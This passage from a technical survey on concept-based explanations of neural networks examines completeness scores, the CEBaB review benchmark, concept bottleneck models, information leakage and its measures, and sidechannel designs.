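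| Concept | Score put back along its own direction | Any map $g$ | Same $g$, new applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Short credit record | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Arbitrary direction | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

The restricted map and the new applicants both expose "short credit record" but not the arbitrary direction, whose inner products are 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.4 for the four kinds of applicant. Because these values all differ, a flexible $g$ can sort the applicants perfectly. A map that allows only a single cutoff misclassifies 2.5% of them, which lowers the score to 0.95. The arbitrary direction is still useful as a control because it scores higher than "short credit record", which shows that a score of 0.9 is not unusual for this layer. None of the controls exposes "would be refused", which has the same direction as "missed payment" here and scores 1 throughout. Exposing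 it requires asking what the concept means in the input.

### Restaurant reviews with measured effects

Real networks are harder to judge, because nobody knows in advance which concepts they use. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) is a benchmark that makes a comparison possible by measuring the effects of concepts directly. It started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them, changing only one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise). This produced 15,089 texts, and five people rated each one on a five-star scale. Because an original review and its edited version differ in one concept, the difference between a model's outputs for the two measures that concept's effect on the model.

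The models did respond to these concepts. When the food changed from bad to good, BERT's predicted rating rose by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star rise in human ratings. When the service changed from bad to good, BERT's predicted rating rose by 1.42 stars, while human ratings rose by only 0.98.

The four concepts also had a completeness score above 0.9 for every model tested (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM). Abraham and colleagues then checked whether explanation methods could predict the measured effects. ConceptSHAP normally divides a score for a whole dataset, so they adapted it to divide the class probabilities for a single review. The table shows the errors for BERT with five classes. The direction error ignores the size of an effect, and is 0 if the predicted and measured effects point the same way and 1 if they are unrelated. The size error ignores the direction.

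| Method | Direction error | Size error | Combined error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| INLP, which removes a concept from the activations | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| S-Learner, a simple model fitted to BERT's outputs | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Output for a similar review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

ConceptSHAP predicted the size of the effects somewhat better than chance, but its direction error was no lower than that of random guesses for any of the four models, whether they had two, three or five classes. A very simple method did better than most others. It looks up another review with the combination of aspects that the edited review should have, and takes the difference between the model's outputs for that review and the original.

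The comparison puts ConceptSHAP at a disadvantage, so it doesn't prove that completeness misleads. ConceptSHAP gives the same estimate whether the food gets better or worse, and can't be right about both, whereas S-Learner and the similar-review method take the specific change as an input. CEBaB does show that four concepts can be nearly sufficient and affect the model, yet an attribution based on their completeness can describe those effects poorly.

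The way Abraham and colleagues found the concept directions raises a further doubt. For each of the four aspects, they trained a linear classifier to separate reviews that mention it, favorably or not, from reviews that don't. Whether a review mentions the food should do little to predict its star rating. Yet the four scores recovered more than 90% of the models' above-chance accuracy, so they probably also carried information about whether the reviewer was pleased. Four random directions would have been a valuable control. If they had scored almost as high, the 0.9 would reflect how easily ratings can be predicted from the layer, and would be little evidence about the role of food, service, ambiance or noise.

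### Models that predict from named concepts

One response to these doubts is to build a network that has to predict from chosen concepts. Koh and colleagues introduced such a design, the concept bottleneck model, in 2020. The first part of the network scores each concept, such as "black wings", on a fixed list. The final step, often a single linear layer, predicts the class from these scores alone. People label the concepts in the training data. An expert can also intervene on a prediction by correcting a wrong concept score, such as the one for a bird's wings, and rerunning the final step.

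The concept scores of such a model are sufficient, and the model uses them, because the final step has no other input. But a score may also carry information beyond the concept it is named for, which is called leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. Training can push the model to encode signs of spread in the score for tumor grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also erase those signs.

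Leakage is possible even if the model is always right about its concepts. Suppose a bank should refuse applicants who are overstretched or have missed a payment, and the score for "missed payment" takes these values:

| Applicant | Score for "missed payment" | Right decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither problem | 0.1 | Approve |
| Overstretched only | 0.4 | Refuse |
| Missed payment, with or without being overstretched | 0.9 | Refuse |

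With a cutoff of 0.5, the score is always right about missed payments. But a final step that refuses everyone above 0.25 also gets every decision right, without using the score for "overstretched". Suppose a loan officer checks an overstretched applicant's file, correctly notes that there was no missed payment, and sets the score to 0. The model then wrongly approves a loan it had correctly refused, even though the officer's information was true.

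### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, $I(a; b)$, which is the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. If $c_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat{c}_i$ the model's score for it and $y$ the correct class, the leakage about the task is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the class. A second measure applies the same idea to pairs of concepts, to detect when one concept's score reveals too much about another.

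In the loan example, suppose each problem affects half of the applicants, independently of the other. Then $H(y)$ is 0.81 bits, and knowing whether an applicant really missed a payment removes 0.31 bits of that uncertainty, or 38%. The model's score for "missed payment" removes all of it, so the leakage is $1 - 0.38 = 0.62$.

Accuracy can't reveal whether a model relies on the concepts themselves. On a set of simple computer-generated images, Parisini and colleagues compared two bottleneck models that were both right about every concept and every class. When they replaced all the concept scores with the true values, one model did as well as a final step trained on true concepts, but the other fell 67 percentage points short. Across eight datasets, the correlation with this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for the leakage measure and from −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure. Giving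 concept accuracy more weight in training reduced leakage but didn't eliminate it.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, ask instead how much the predicted scores add for someone who already knows the true value of every concept:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c).$$

To estimate this, they train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, and compare how well the two predict the class. In tests on synthetic data, the estimates mostly fell when the researchers put less extra information into the scores. A few estimates were negative, though the true quantity can't be, which shows how hard it is to measure.

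The two definitions disagree about the loan example. The true values of both concepts determine every decision, so the scores add no information and the measure of Makonnen and colleagues is 0. The measure of Parisini and colleagues is 0.62 because the information about being overstretched is in the wrong place. The definition of Makonnen and colleagues suits an analyst who wants to know whether the model relies on something outside the list. The measure of Parisini and colleagues is more useful to someone who plans to correct individual concepts, for whom misplaced information matters just as much as information from outside the list.

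### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage results from the training objective. Training rewards a concept's score for predicting the concept but doesn't penalize it for carrying other information. In principle, a single score could encode the whole input and still meet the objective. They therefore add a penalty that pulls each score toward a fixed value determined by its concept, for example 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. A stronger penalty leaves less room in the score for other information.

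To measure what ordinary bottleneck models keep, they left some image attributes off the concept list and checked how much the scores revealed about them beyond what the listed concepts did. On a dataset of simple three-dimensional shapes, the scores removed 18% of the uncertainty about attributes that help with the task and 21% of the uncertainty about orientation, which is irrelevant to the task. With the strongest penalty, both figures were 0.

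The effect on accuracy shows how much the models had depended on leaked information. In a second dataset of rendered objects, the task was to recognize an object's shape from concepts that don't determine it. The ordinary bottleneck model was right 99.9% of the time, and the model with the strongest penalty was right 24.9% of the time. A user who took the ordinary model's concept list as the reason for its answers would have been badly misled. On photographs, accuracy fell less, from 77.6% to 73.5% for bird species and from 91.1% to 88.7% for animals. The penalty doesn't always work. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, even the strongest version reduced the share of uncertainty removed only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy acceptable because the predictions rely less on information outside the list.

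### An extra channel beside the concepts

Other designs openly let additional information through by adding a sidechannel, an extra vector with no assigned meaning that goes to the final step along with the concepts. The completeness score that Havasi and colleagues proposed for such models can be 1 even if a prediction is opaque. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* gives an example. Suppose the concepts contain everything the task requires, but the final linear layer gives every concept a weight of zero and uses only one sidechannel neuron. The neuron repeats information that is also in the concepts, so the completeness score is 1, but the weights show only that the prediction depends on an unnamed neuron.

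The paper's own measure, the Sidechannel Independence Score, tests use directly. It replaces the sidechannel with a value that doesn't depend on the input and counts how often the prediction stays the same. If 600 of 1,000 predictions stay the same, the score is 0.6. (The paper gives the margin of error in this case as 2 percentage points, but its formula gives about 4.)

Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, which means that they relied heavily on the sidechannel. They did so even when they didn't need it, in a task where they added two handwritten digits and the concepts were the digits themselves. Penalizing this reliance during training reduced it, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. On photographs of celebrities, the most accurate linear model had an accuracy of 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. In one of the tasks, predicting whether a person is young, many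 of its largest weights were on unnamed neurons without the penalty and on concepts such as gray hair with it.

Sufficient concepts can also go unused because the final step is too simple to use them. If the right answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present and no otherwise (XOR), the concepts determine it, but no weighted sum of them can separate yes from no. A model with a linear final step will therefore learn to send something like "the first concept without the second" through the sidechannel. On the digit task, models of this kind were either accurate and completely dependent on the sidechannel, or independent of it and very inaccurate.

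### When leakage is useful

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that most researchers in this field are wrong to treat leakage as a defect to eliminate when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is in practice. If the list lacks "scales", for instance, a model that sees only the listed concepts may be unable to recognize reptiles. Leakage can supply the missing information. Espinosa Zarlenga calls it benign if the extra information makes up for the gaps in the list and the information about each listed concept stays in the part of the score that an intervention changes. People can then correct a concept without destroying the extra information.

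The evidence comes mainly from photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labeled concepts, such as wing color and size. Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the concepts and compared a model with almost no leakage to one with 500 additional unnamed neurons. The second model's training penalized wrong predictions made after someone set all the concepts to their true values. It identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for the first, and predicted the concepts about as well. It also improved when people corrected its concepts.

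With 22 concepts, several leaky models that had trained without the penalty hardly improved, or even got worse, as people corrected more concepts. When Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the test with all 112 concepts, which are enough to identify the species, every leaky model responded to corrections. The complete list removed much of the harm but not all of it, since the models that had failed with 22 concepts still responded less than the model with almost no leakage, and one of them improved only slightly.

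Correcting a concept can also destroy leaked information. In an experiment with animal photographs that used only 9 of 85 concepts, some models stored this information in the same numbers that a correction overwrites. When trained with the penalty, these models were at first more accurate than the model with almost no leakage, but their accuracy fell as people corrected more concepts.

This is a good defense of leaky models as tools. An expert who wants accurate predictions and the option to correct them may reasonably prefer the model with 73.3% accuracy. It is a weaker defense of their explanations. The concepts can't account for the nearly 26 points of additional accuracy, and Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are only partial. To show that the two models treat concepts alike, the paper compares the five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the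 same. This overlap is striking, but 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. Replacing the unnamed neurons with constants and counting the changed predictions would be a better test.

A network can also learn separately to respond to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with the same penalty, and correcting 22 of its neurons then improved its predictions, although training had never rewarded those neurons for predicting concepts. Interventions show what a model does with a concept after someone sets it, but not how much the model relied on it before.

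### Do more complete explanations help to predict the model?

An explanation that captures what a model does should help someone predict the model's behavior. Simulation tests check this by giving a person or a program an explanation and asking what the model will output. If the explanation includes an applicant's score on the concept "would be refused", the simulator can predict the output for that applicant perfectly. A fair test therefore has to ask about new or altered inputs, for which the simulator must judge the concepts without using the model.

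CEBaB comes close to such a test, but formulas rather than people predict how the model would react to an edited review. S-Learner, one of the best methods, fits a logistic regression that predicts the model's output from labels such as "food: positive" and "service: negative", then compares the predictions for the labels before and after the edit. The four concepts were therefore useful for predicting the model's output when the method knew whether each aspect was good, bad or absent. ConceptSHAP used the same four concepts but couldn't predict the direction of change.

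The user studies described earlier don't settle whether completeness helps, because they didn't vary completeness alone. TCAV helped people a great deal though it doesn't guarantee completeness, and people could hardly tell MCD's concepts apart even though their contributions add up exactly.

Leakage limits what any simulator can learn from a list of concepts. In the experiment by Parisini and colleagues, the leaky model predicted both the concepts and the classes perfectly. A user who therefore expected it to stay right when given the true concepts would have been wrong at least 67% of the time.
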